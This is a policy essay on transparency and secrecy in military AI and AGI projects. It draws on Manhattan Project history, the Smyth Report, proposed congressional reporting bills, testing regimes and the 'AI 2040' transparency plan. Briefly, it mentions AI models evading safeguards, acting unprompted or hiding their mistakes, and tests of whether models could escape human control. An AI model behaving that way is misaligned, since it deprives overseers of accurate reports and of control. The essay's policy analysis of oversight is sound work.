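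Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power would win. He thought the best protection was for good people to get AGI first. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He also thinks good people would be tempted to abuse that much power. He favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists can't get the weights.

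He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he thinks officials will exaggerate this drawback. He also concedes that the same small group would make the decisions, though more people would take part in the discussion beforehand. He says he is not confident in the argument as a whole. Much of it depends on his claim that rivals can't race much harder than they already do. He cites the history of the atomic bomb in support, but that history partly contradicts the claim.

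### The case for secrecy

Disclosure can help a rival even when it contains no technical detail. Shapin writes that the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project was that an atomic bomb was possible, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it. If the United States announced that AI had found a way to detect submarines, its rivals would know that the search was worth funding. This argument applies to rivals that have the means to follow up and don't already know. A rival with a good spy or a comparable model would gain much less.

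Disclosing a system's failures can also help an enemy. Legislators need to know that Maven's accuracy once fell below 30 percent in bad weather, so they can ask for improvements. But until someone fixes the flaw, an enemy who knew about it could wait for clouds before moving its missile launchers. Keeping the flaw secret avoids helping the enemy, but it also reduces the pressure on officials to fix it.

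Disclosure might speed up a race too. The leaders of the American bomb programme wanted to keep Germany and Japan ignorant of it, partly so that Germany wouldn't speed up its own work and partly to surprise both countries. The first reason assumes that a rival isn't already doing all it can and would do more if alarmed, which Kokotajlo now doubts.

Supporters of secrecy can accept that somebody must check the executive but prefer that cleared overseers do it. Representative John Garamendi (2026) writes in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress has at times taken an active part in overseeing nuclear weapons since their invention. Cleared overseers need access, expertise and independence, and the American record on military AI so far gives reason to doubt that they have enough of any of these. But giving them more of each could still do less harm than publishing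 sensitive facts.

### Proposals for a state AGI project

Some people want to move AGI development into a government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The same year, Aschenbrenner predicted that the core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location by about 2028. Security is a large part of the reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

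Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to build such a project, but uses interviews with experts to design the oversight it would need. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. The project would have its own auditors and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could stay anonymous by having a stand-in argue their case. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

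This design is a detailed proposal for relying on cleared overseers. It would bring bad news to the leadership quickly, but the reports would go to the board, selected executive officials and the project's own staff. If a president ignored the board, someone would have to tell Congress before it could defend the board's authority. The design doesn't rule out telling Congress or the public more.

Critics of a state project reply that most military technology is built on an open industrial base. To build bombers, governments buy electricity, steel and jet engines from private companies and keep only the last few steps of production secret. If AI is similar, an army can buy the same models as everyone else and protect the data and software it adds to them. The Pentagon already works roughly this way, with commercial models running inside classified systems.

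Supporters of a state project answer that an AGI able to do research unaided would be closer to a finished weapon than to a supply of electricity. Training one might also take so much computing power that governments could control it as they control uranium enrichment. The critics describe today's AI better, because armies still have to do a lot of work to make a model useful. That might change if AI could do most of that work itself. An open base also improves insight, since millions of civilians find faults in models closely related to the ones the military uses.

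### What Congress and Stalin knew about the bomb

Kokotajlo observes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, though Congress did know that the project existed. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, written by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson in February 1945, describes the "constant problem" of getting money from Congress while protecting the secret. By then the project had spent $1.2 billion, and about 120,000 people were working on it. Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for more money in closed session. He declined to answer several of its questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

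Legislators had heard rumours of waste from constituents. The War Department had already stopped Senator Harry Truman's committee on military spending from visiting the plant near Pasco, Washington. Now Congressman Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that he himself did not know what the project was. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and the like, and suggested that two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" might tour the main sites.

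General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told about the bomb. Nearly all the others voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Truman learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. In the podcast interview that The National Interest summarised, Wellerstein said Congress was a bigger threat to the project than the Germans, the Japanese or the Soviets, because it could have ended the funding. Secrecy therefore protected the project from the people with the legal right to stop it. A defender of that secrecy could answer that the bomb worked, and that Congress could hardly have debated it in public without alerting Germany.

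The Soviet government learned much more about the bomb project than Congress did. In October 1941, it received a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also guessed that the Americans had a secret project because papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in their journals, according to The New York Review of Books. Soviet agents later got information from laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. American investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), but they did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

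Stalin made little use of this knowledge at first. His country was fighting for survival, and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected that the reports were a trap. As late as May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

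The Soviet Union therefore knew about Western work on the bomb for almost four years without racing as hard as it could. This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that announcements make little difference because rivals find out anyway. A government can learn the facts from its spies and still not act on them until something public and undeniable happens. But Hiroshima was the destruction of a city, so it is a poor guide to how governments would react to a published list of an AI system's abilities. Governments have also been watching AI improve in public for years, so another announcement would probably alarm them less.

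Estimates differ on how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project. The most valuable source, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow a sketch of the bomb and explained how to detonate it. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs calls the 1949 Soviet test the direct result of espionage. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's history, says the Soviets would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without stolen secrets. A 1994 FAS article estimates that espionage saved them about two years.

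Holloway's account is more convincing because it includes things spies could not supply, such as uranium. The Soviet Union already had excellent physicists, but in August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Wellerstein also doubts that nuclear secrecy does much more than slow other countries slightly.

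The physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, hoped that more openness could prevent an arms race. Holloway thinks it probably would not have, since Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs in advance. The American monopoly alarmed Stalin, and openness would have left it in place.

### What the Smyth Report published

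On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Truman personally approved its publication. It described the laboratories, the production sites and the basic physics of the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). The British had been reluctant to see it published, and other critics said it would help the Soviets too much. More than 103,000 copies sold by the end of 1946.

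The sponsors of the Smyth Report had two reasons for releasing it (Wellerstein, 2017, *The Smyth Report*). Bush and the chemist James Conant thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to show the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project what they could now talk about, with anything not in the report remaining secret. He thought that without a clear boundary, so many people would let things slip that nothing would stay hidden.

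The rules for the Smyth Report allowed only information that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in making a bomb. Smyth left numerical constants out of his draft chapter on Los Alamos, according to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012). Oppenheimer disliked the result because security cuts had removed so much of the laboratory's work. The published report covers physics at length but includes rather little of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that took up much of the effort.

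Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls Smyth's (1945) report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, brilliantly misleading. The physicist Frank von Hippel replies that the report was accurate, and that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves. Von Hippel's description is fairer. Smyth tells readers in his preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis. Wellerstein attributes the report's bias towards physics partly to the secrecy rules and partly to the physicists who dominated the project and saw the bomb as their achievement.

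Soviet scientists read the report eagerly, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the more detailed information Fuchs gave them. Deleting information after publishing it can also draw attention to it. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium site. A later edition omitted the sentence. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence in the Russian translation, whose publishers said they had used the later edition. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, so they may have learned from the deletion what the Americans wanted to hide.

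The Smyth Report is good evidence that a government can explain a secret weapon to the public without revealing the hardest parts of building it. It is weaker evidence that the public can consent to such a weapon, because it appeared after the United States had built the bomb and used it twice. Citizens could still discuss what to do next, but it was too late for them to discuss whether to build the bomb.

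### Where the comparison fails

A secret AI project could be much harder to notice than the Manhattan Project. Members of Congress heard about the Manhattan Project because it employed their constituents and the War Department kept asking them for money. An AI company can fund its research privately, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its models are doing. Engel could threaten an investigation because the War Department needed his committee's approval, which a privately funded company might never need.

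Theft would also be more serious with AGI than it was with the atomic bomb. Fuchs's sketch was valuable, but the Soviet Union still needed hundreds of thousands of workers to mine uranium and build plants. Whoever stole an AGI's weights would need only enough chips to run it. This is a strong reason to guard the weights, but a much weaker reason to hide what the system can do.

An advanced AI could help its owners catch leakers and speed up their own research, and could advise them on keeping power. The atomic bomb couldn't help General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, with leakers or research. Abuse of power within the country is therefore a bigger worry with AI than it was with the bomb, which strengthens the case for letting people outside the project see what happens inside it.

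Using the bomb would also end the wartime secrecy about its existence. Much other nuclear secrecy continued after the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Military AI may never be revealed through use in the same way, since a government can use it for years to plan operations or watch its own citizens without revealing what it can do.

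## What would legislators, auditors and testers need to know?

Officials who oversee a military AI system need to know enough to decide whether to fund, deploy, restrict or stop it. Suppose the Pentagon wants a new language model to rank targets. A committee deciding whether to fund it needs evidence that the model does the job better than the software it would replace. The official who approves its use needs to know how often it fails, and in what conditions. Anyone setting limits on the model needs to know what staff use it for. Anyone responsible for stopping it needs to hear about problems quickly and know who can switch it off.

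The table suggests who would need each kind of information, and how soon.

| Information | Who needs it most | When |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do, including things nobody asked for | Testers and the official who approves deployment | Before deployment and after each major update |
| How often it fails, and in what conditions | Testers and commanders, with a summary for Congress | Before deployment and after each major update |
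| What the military uses it for | Congress and auditors | Before each new kind of use, then yearly |
| What has gone wrong | Commanders and the Pentagon, then Congress | Immediately for commanders, within days for Congress |
| Who has access to the model weights | The Pentagon's security staff | Before signing a contract, and within days of a breach |
| Who can change the model or switch it off | Commanders and government lawyers | Before signing a contract, and whenever this changes |

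Auditors work too slowly to help with urgent decisions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases of AI by four agencies, including the Pentagon. The audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026, and the newest contracts in it dated from February 2025. Such an audit can improve later contracts but comes too late to stop a model that is misranking targets today. Its strength is access to information such as the classified list of more than 200 AI activities that GAO reviewed before choosing its four Pentagon cases. GAO found that the agencies had trouble getting experts and arranging early testing, and that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI.

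The Pentagon's inspector general can press officials while their work is still under way. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the AI office should have had a charter by June 2022 but still had only a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The office finished another overdue document, its plan for carrying out the Pentagon's AI strategy, before the final report appeared, perhaps because inspectors were asking about it. But the inspectors postponed their planned examination of how the office bought and developed AI so they could concentrate on the missing policies, and their report therefore gives little evidence of whether the AI worked.

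### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would make large AI contractors report to the Pentagon. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. According to Vincent, the rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions.

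Each company would have to describe its security measures and say who has access to its model weights and training. It would also have to report sabotage, unauthorised access, and past cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. It would have to certify at least once every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

New problems would have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as theft of the weights, after discovering it, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. The longer deadline makes some sense, because engineers may need time to work out whether a strange result was a fluke. But the seven days start when the company discovers that the problem is material, which gives it some control over when the report is due. If an engineer noticed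 in March that a model was hiding its mistakes, and managers accepted in June that this mattered, the company might report it in June and still claim to have met the deadline.

The $100 million threshold could also cause arguments. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies had ceilings above that figure, but actual spending could fall below the threshold. A company whose model reached the military through another contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, might have no large contract of its own.

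The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. Legislators often try to attach such measures to the annual defence authorization act, which Congress passes nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the 2027 act on 8 December. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

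Representative Jackson of Texas offered a weaker proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under it, the Pentagon would publish voluntary security guidance for AI contractors and report to Congress on the results by July 2028.

Banks told Vincent that his bill would "give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". That aim is reasonable, but the bill would not inform Congress or the public, because companies would report to the defence department. The reports would also be about the companies, while some of the worst failures happen within the military. In the Minab strike, the outdated record and the staff who reportedly trusted Maven too much were both the military's, so a supplier could have fully complied with the bill and had nothing to report.

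### Telling Congress

Gillibrand had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, that would give Congress much more information. It would label some uses of AI "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations against outside systems and analysis of people inside the United States. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such use in writing. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to test the system under realistic conditions, review its legality and make sure it kept logs that investigators could use.

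The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the missions, the tests, the system's limitations and the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment, but it would have to explain why.

The word "category" could weaken this requirement. Once the committees had heard about AI that recommends targets, the Pentagon might replace the model with a much less reliable one and argue that the category was not new. The bill is stricter about autonomous weapons. Before fielding one that the bill permits, the Pentagon would have to certify that the weapon met the rules and report any substantial change to its algorithms since the last certification.

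Congress would have to pass a resolution naming any autonomous weapon outside the permitted types, and its approval would expire after three years. Without a resolution, the project would stop. This would shift the burden of assembling votes, which usually falls on a project's opponents, to its supporters. When a president only has to notify Congress, legislators who object need enough votes to stop the project, possibly over a veto.

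The bill would also require contractors to report incidents to the Pentagon by the same deadlines, 72 hours for a stolen model and seven days for worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to tell the armed services committees, so Congress could learn of a theft within ten days of its discovery and of worrying behaviour within 14. The contractor's seven days would start once a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to be material, so managers could not delay the deadline by disagreeing.

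Two details of the bill would leave the Pentagon with a lot of control. The contractor rules would apply only to companies that supply the Pentagon with a model the defence secretary has designated as "frontier". The first reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the AI office that promotes the technology. The bill partly offsets this by sending copies to several other offices, including US Cyber Command, so it would be harder for one official to suppress a report.

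People who work with the software also need a way to report problems. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities that would protect disclosures by service members, civilian staff and contractors. An analyst who saw colleagues approving targets without checking them might use it, if the final rules covered such cases. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out a gap in the protection. The draft would only bar officials from taking adverse contract action against someone on the basis of a report alone, so an official who found a second reason might still do so.

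Other bills would send reports through civilian agencies. One from Representative Moran would require AI companies to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days, according to PYMNTS. For the most serious threats, the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress. This route could cover companies without military contracts.

### Deeks's remedies

In Just Security, Deeks argues that Congress should regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action. She suggested in a March 2026 lecture that the law could require the president to approve high-risk uses (Handrinos 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). She favours procedural rules because they are easier to agree on than which uses to ban. If Congress can't pass such a law, she thinks it should at least require the executive branch to report how it uses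 AI.

Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and an executive process for reviewing high-risk tools before agencies use them. Government lawyers could then raise objections while officials are still choosing the algorithm and its data. She expects allies, technology companies and state governments to help too, since they sometimes see what the executive is doing and have some leverage over it. She said that none of these overseers is perfect or sees everything.

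### How well has Congress used secret reports?

Covert action is activity meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American government's role. The president must approve each operation in a document called a finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight senior members of Congress. A similar requirement for AI would record who approved a dangerous use, so a president could not easily blame subordinates or the software.

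The system has sometimes given Congress real power. In the early 1980s the intelligence committees knew that the CIA was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Congress restricted funding for that support, then cut it off in 1984.

Officials on the president's National Security Council staff kept the Contras supplied anyway. In a finding signed in January 1986, President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. In 1991 Congress tightened the law, which now requires written findings and forbids a president to approve an operation retroactively. These rules make evasion riskier, but the committees still depend mainly on the executive to tell them that an operation exists.

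Cyber operations are a closer precedent because the Pentagon carries them out with software. Since 2017, the defence secretary has had to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The notices are secret, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are. In 2018, the White House adopted secret rules for cyberattacks. Legislators from both parties complained in 2019 that the White House had not let them read the rules, and Congress demanded them in that year's defence act.

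Military use of AI is harder to report to Congress than an arms sale or a cyberattack. Those are events that officials can describe in a notice, whereas staff at a headquarters may consult an AI model thousands of times a day. Congress can't usefully read about every prompt, so it would need notice of new kinds of use and serious incidents, along with regular figures on how often people reject the model's advice. If rejections fell sharply, a committee could ask whether the model had improved or people had stopped checking its advice.

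### Testing before deployment

A committee notified that a system is "reliable" can't judge that claim unless someone independent has tested the system. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to check weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. Major weapons generally can't go into full production until the office has reported to Congress on how they performed in realistic tests. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office's civilian posts by about three quarters. Staffing has partly recovered, but the office now has to test AI as well as ships and missiles.

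A rule that relies on the start of full production doesn't fit AI, because a supplier may replace a commercial model every few months and the military can give it to thousands of people without building anything. Gillibrand's bill would instead require testing before the first operational use and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative way of testing designated programmes. A faster route would suit software that changes often, as long as people outside the programme still ran the tests.

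Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake on one in every thousand targets. The chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without one is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Testers who saw 3,000 clean trials could therefore be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, even a rate of one in a thousand would mean a serious mistake about every three days. The result would also apply only to the version and conditions tested, so trials in clear weather would reveal little about how Maven performs in cloud.

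Testers need to examine the staff as well as the software. They could secretly plant 100 outdated records in an exercise, including some that describe schools as barracks, and count how many the targeting team approved. They could then repeat the exercise at twice the pace. If the team approved 10 of the planted records at the slower pace and 40 at the faster one, commanders would know that working faster had made the team's checks less reliable, even if the model had performed identically both times.

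Testers need access to the version the military will use, realistic data and the system's logs. They also need the power to publish an unwelcome result inside the government. A company's own test scores are useful for deciding what to try first, but the company usually doesn't have access to the classified data or the people its model will work with.

### Preparing for AGI

Legislators have begun to plan for systems that don't exist yet. The defence authorization act for 2026 created a steering committee of senior national security officials to set policy on AGI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025.

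Several proposals for the 2027 act would have the Pentagon watch China's progress. The advocacy group With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) asked that the Pentagon assess this progress in its annual report on Chinese military power, and that its AI chief address threats from AGI. An amendment in the U.S. House (2026) would create a team to monitor progress towards AGI in China and other rival states, using classified reporting from the intelligence agencies.

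Legislators also need to know how far American companies have got. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a speech to AI researchers, Mark Beall, who worked at the Pentagon in 2018, called for "radical transparency" between the leading AI companies and the government. He also wanted classified tests of whether models could help make weapons or escape human control, so that policymakers would have evidence before they had to act.

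A clause in Gillibrand's Senate bill comes close to providing that warning. It would require a contractor to report any material increase in a model's ability to automate research towards more powerful AI that it had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. The clause covers models the contractor has developed, not only those it supplies to the military. Congress could hear within about two weeks, whereas Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability. But a company could avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon. And if the government were helping to keep such an increase secret, the defence secretary could free the company from the duty by designating none of the models it supplies.

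### What would oversight cost?

Delay is the most practical objection. A commander whose software can't find a new type of decoy may want an update tonight, and people could die during a 15-day wait. Gillibrand's exception for urgent cases covers only the notice to Congress, so the update would still have to be tested first. The Pentagon could shorten the wait by preparing standard tests in advance and running them automatically on each update, with longer trials for bigger changes. Wiley Rein also warns that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if they must report every weakness. That would deprive the military of early access, so the rules should distinguish a flaw in a prototype from one in a system that officers are using.

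Overseers may also fail to understand what they receive. Requiring more reports could make this worse, since Congress already gets well over a thousand a year from the Pentagon. A few legislators with expert staff would learn more from test data and a chance to question the testers than from another long report. This is the best argument for Deeks's joint committee, though its staff would need high-level clearances and salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

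Leaks are a risk, especially leaks of notices that describe an unfixed weakness. But committees don't need most of the information that would be especially useful to an enemy. They can judge whether a breach was serious without receiving the model weights, and whether a targeting system is reliable without seeing upcoming targets. Committees already handle secrets about covert action and cyber operations, so informing them about AI systems probably adds little risk compared with giving a model to a large military staff.

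It is harder to help legislators who are barred from discussing what they are told. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret National Security Agency surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult his staff, felt unable to evaluate the programme. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The public learned of the programme more than two years later, from the New York Times.

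Expert staff with clearances could have helped Rockefeller understand the programme, but he still couldn't have told voters about it. Legislators in that position can object privately, try to cut off the money or persuade colleagues who have also had the briefing. They can't easily build public support for a vote when they aren't allowed to say what it is about. Jackson's amendment would require an unclassified report to Congress with an optional secret annex. Legislators could discuss the unclassified part openly, but the Pentagon would write the first draft of it.

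## What could be published without helping adversaries?

Officials could publish a good deal about what military AI does, what rules govern it and how it has failed, as long as they hold back the details that would let an enemy copy or fool it. When judging whether to publish a fact, it helps to ask what voters or legislators could decide better if they knew it, and what new things it would let an enemy do.

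| Information | Value to the public | Value to an adversary | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a capability | High | Usually low, but high if it is a surprise | Public, with rare exceptions |
| Rules of use | High | Low for general rules, high for exact thresholds | Public, without the thresholds |
| Test results | High | Low for averages, high for a breakdown by conditions | Averages public, breakdown to cleared overseers |
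| Incident reports | High | High until someone fixes the flaw, then low | Short public notice at once, details after the repair |
| Scale of use | Moderate | Low once an operation is over | Public totals |
| Algorithms | High for outside experts, low for most voters | High | Mostly secret if they are specific to the military |
| Model weights | Very low | Very high | Secret |
| Targeting data | Low before a strike, higher after it | Very high before a strike | Secret, with records to overseers afterwards |

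Whether a test result is safe to publish depends on its level of detail as much as its subject. Suppose a system finds 90 percent of missile launchers in the open but only 30 percent of those under a certain kind of netting. Publishing only the average, say 75 percent, would give taxpayers a fair idea of what they have bought without revealing which netting works against the system. But the average can mislead the public if the testers put most of the launchers in the open, so someone with a security clearance should confirm that the tests resembled the conditions the military expects.

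Facts that are harmless on their own can help an adversary when combined. If one report stated that a headquarters had 50 analysts and another that each target took an analyst five minutes to check, an enemy could work out that the headquarters could check 600 an hour, and put out more decoys than that. One office should therefore review related disclosures together.

Secrets also lose value to an enemy faster than to the public. A target list is very useful to the enemy before the strikes and of little use afterward, but voters may still want to know a year later why a particular building was on it.

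The US military already discloses some uses of AI. After strikes in Iraq in 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, describes this as the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes.

### What militaries mean by transparency

Governments that promise "transparent" military AI often mean that their own forces will understand it. Branka Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, calls this internal transparency, as distinct from external transparency, which means giving information to other governments or the public. A US-led political declaration of 2023, endorsed by 54 states when she wrote, calls for military AI whose methods, data and documentation are transparent to "their relevant defense personnel". A state could meet that standard without telling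 its citizens anything.

Internal transparency can mean showing operators what the AI is doing as it happens or explaining afterwards why it did it. The US National Academies distinguish the two. An Israeli colonel said he was sometimes satisfied if he could trace the critical steps, without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. That may be enough to use a system, but Marijan argues that investigating a possible war crime requires more, because investigators have to tell a malfunction from a bad human decision.

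Militaries resist external transparency partly because an enemy might use it to corrupt their data. If an enemy knew that a model relied on particular public photographs, for example, it could plant misleading ones. This is a better reason to keep data sources secret than to hide who must approve a strike. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested that states exchange information about their procedures for deploying weapons and about the type and degree of human control in each system. That information would not reveal much about how to fool the software.

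States could also agree on tests without publishing the scores. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary international body that would set standards for AI used in targeting, while each government used its own staff to run the tests. The public would then know what passing meant, but would still have to trust a government's account of its own weapons. Confirmation by an independent office, such as the Pentagon's operational testers, would make the results more credible.

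Marijan adds that a system tested in Ukraine may behave differently in a desert, and she favours approving it again before deploying it in such a different environment. A government could announce whether it had renewed the approval and keep the results secret. She expects many military uses of AI to stay hidden and sets a more modest goal of "translucency" for the uses that matter most to global security.

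### Kokotajlo's proposed disclosures

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay tentatively suggests three disclosures to put his compromise between openness and secrecy into practice. They are meant for AI companies, so applying them to militaries needs separate consideration.

Once a company's AI reached a certain level on agreed tests, he would have the company post its best internal capability scores on a public leaderboard, including those of models it had not released.

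Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model they were still using internally. The researchers would be heavily monitored while they looked for dangerous behaviour and worked on making the models safer.

Finally, each company would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough, and keep it up to date. The public could comment on it, and employees could criticise it online without getting approval. Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking the safety case. He doubts that publishing the safety arguments would help China in the AI race.

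Scores for military AI could be published when they measure general skills such as programming or planning. Publishing a score for finding submarines in sonar recordings would help adversaries, because a sudden rise would alert them to a breakthrough.

Wide access would be much riskier. If one in a thousand of the researchers secretly worked for a rival, that rival would have ten people using the model. A company might accept this because those ten would not get the weights, although they could collect the model's answers to help train a copy. The Pentagon could not accept it for a model connected to classified intelligence. It could let researchers test the same underlying model without the classified data, but they would miss failures that the data caused.

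The safety case would carry over best. A public summary for targeting software could list the main safety claims, the assumptions behind them and who was responsible for each. One claim would have to be that someone checks old records before a strike. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), in which China's state broadcaster CCTV relays an American news report, suggests that it was unclear who was responsible for this check before the Minab school strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Anyone writing a safety case would have had to assign the check to someone, and outsiders could have asked about it without seeing any targets.

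### The "AI 2040" transparency plan

The "AI 2040" transparency plan of July 2026 considers much more radical openness. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to make AI development safer and that each can check that the other is complying. The plan compares four options for frontier AI research.

**Total research transparency** would make nearly all research public, including algorithms, code and documentation. Companies would keep the model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items inside their research data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments with the same access as the companies' own researchers. To protect the weights, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte a second, and the public could see a copy of everything that left. At that speed, a thief would need almost four months to extract a ten-terabyte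 model, but only 12 days to extract a one-terabyte model. The limit would protect small models only if somebody noticed the theft in the public copy.

**Filtered transparency** would keep the research inside a guarded site, with American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave once both sides approved them, possibly with passages removed. Researchers could also come and go.

**Algorithmic security** would confine the researchers and auditors to the site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside, because people can memorise an algorithm. Finished models could still go to the data centres that serve customers. The public would have to trust the auditors because it would have almost no information to check their work.

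**A halt to large-scale AI research** would leave no new algorithms to protect. Inspectors could enforce it by checking declarations of computing power and visiting sites, without reading companies' code. This option belongs to a separate plan, because the main plan lets companies keep training new models.

One very rough guess is that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. The people who made it say they are not security experts. The ranking is more believable than the percentages. Even filtered transparency would leak a lot, because researchers would still remember the ideas when they went home.

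They still prefer total research transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Under the more secretive options, a few officials would decide which AI was safe, and many of the experts advising them would work for the companies being regulated. If the evidence were public, anyone could challenge a weak safety case. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would see each one immediately. The two governments would restrict the development of new algorithms to limit the damage from leaks, leaving fewer valuable secrets to steal.

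The paper acknowledges some drawbacks to the plan. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

Much of this reasoning depends on the agreement with China. Without it, the United States would be publishing its algorithms while China kept its algorithms secret, and nothing would slow the development of new ones. Chinese companies are only months behind, which limits what they would gain, but an American government would find one-sided publication hard to defend.

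Military work would be hard to fit into the plan even with an agreement. The plan would require logs from AI used for dangerous research and give safety researchers access to them, which a government designing a secret weapon would not accept. Openness would also do less to discourage a military race than a commercial one, because an army's advantage depends on its data, equipment and training as well as its algorithms.

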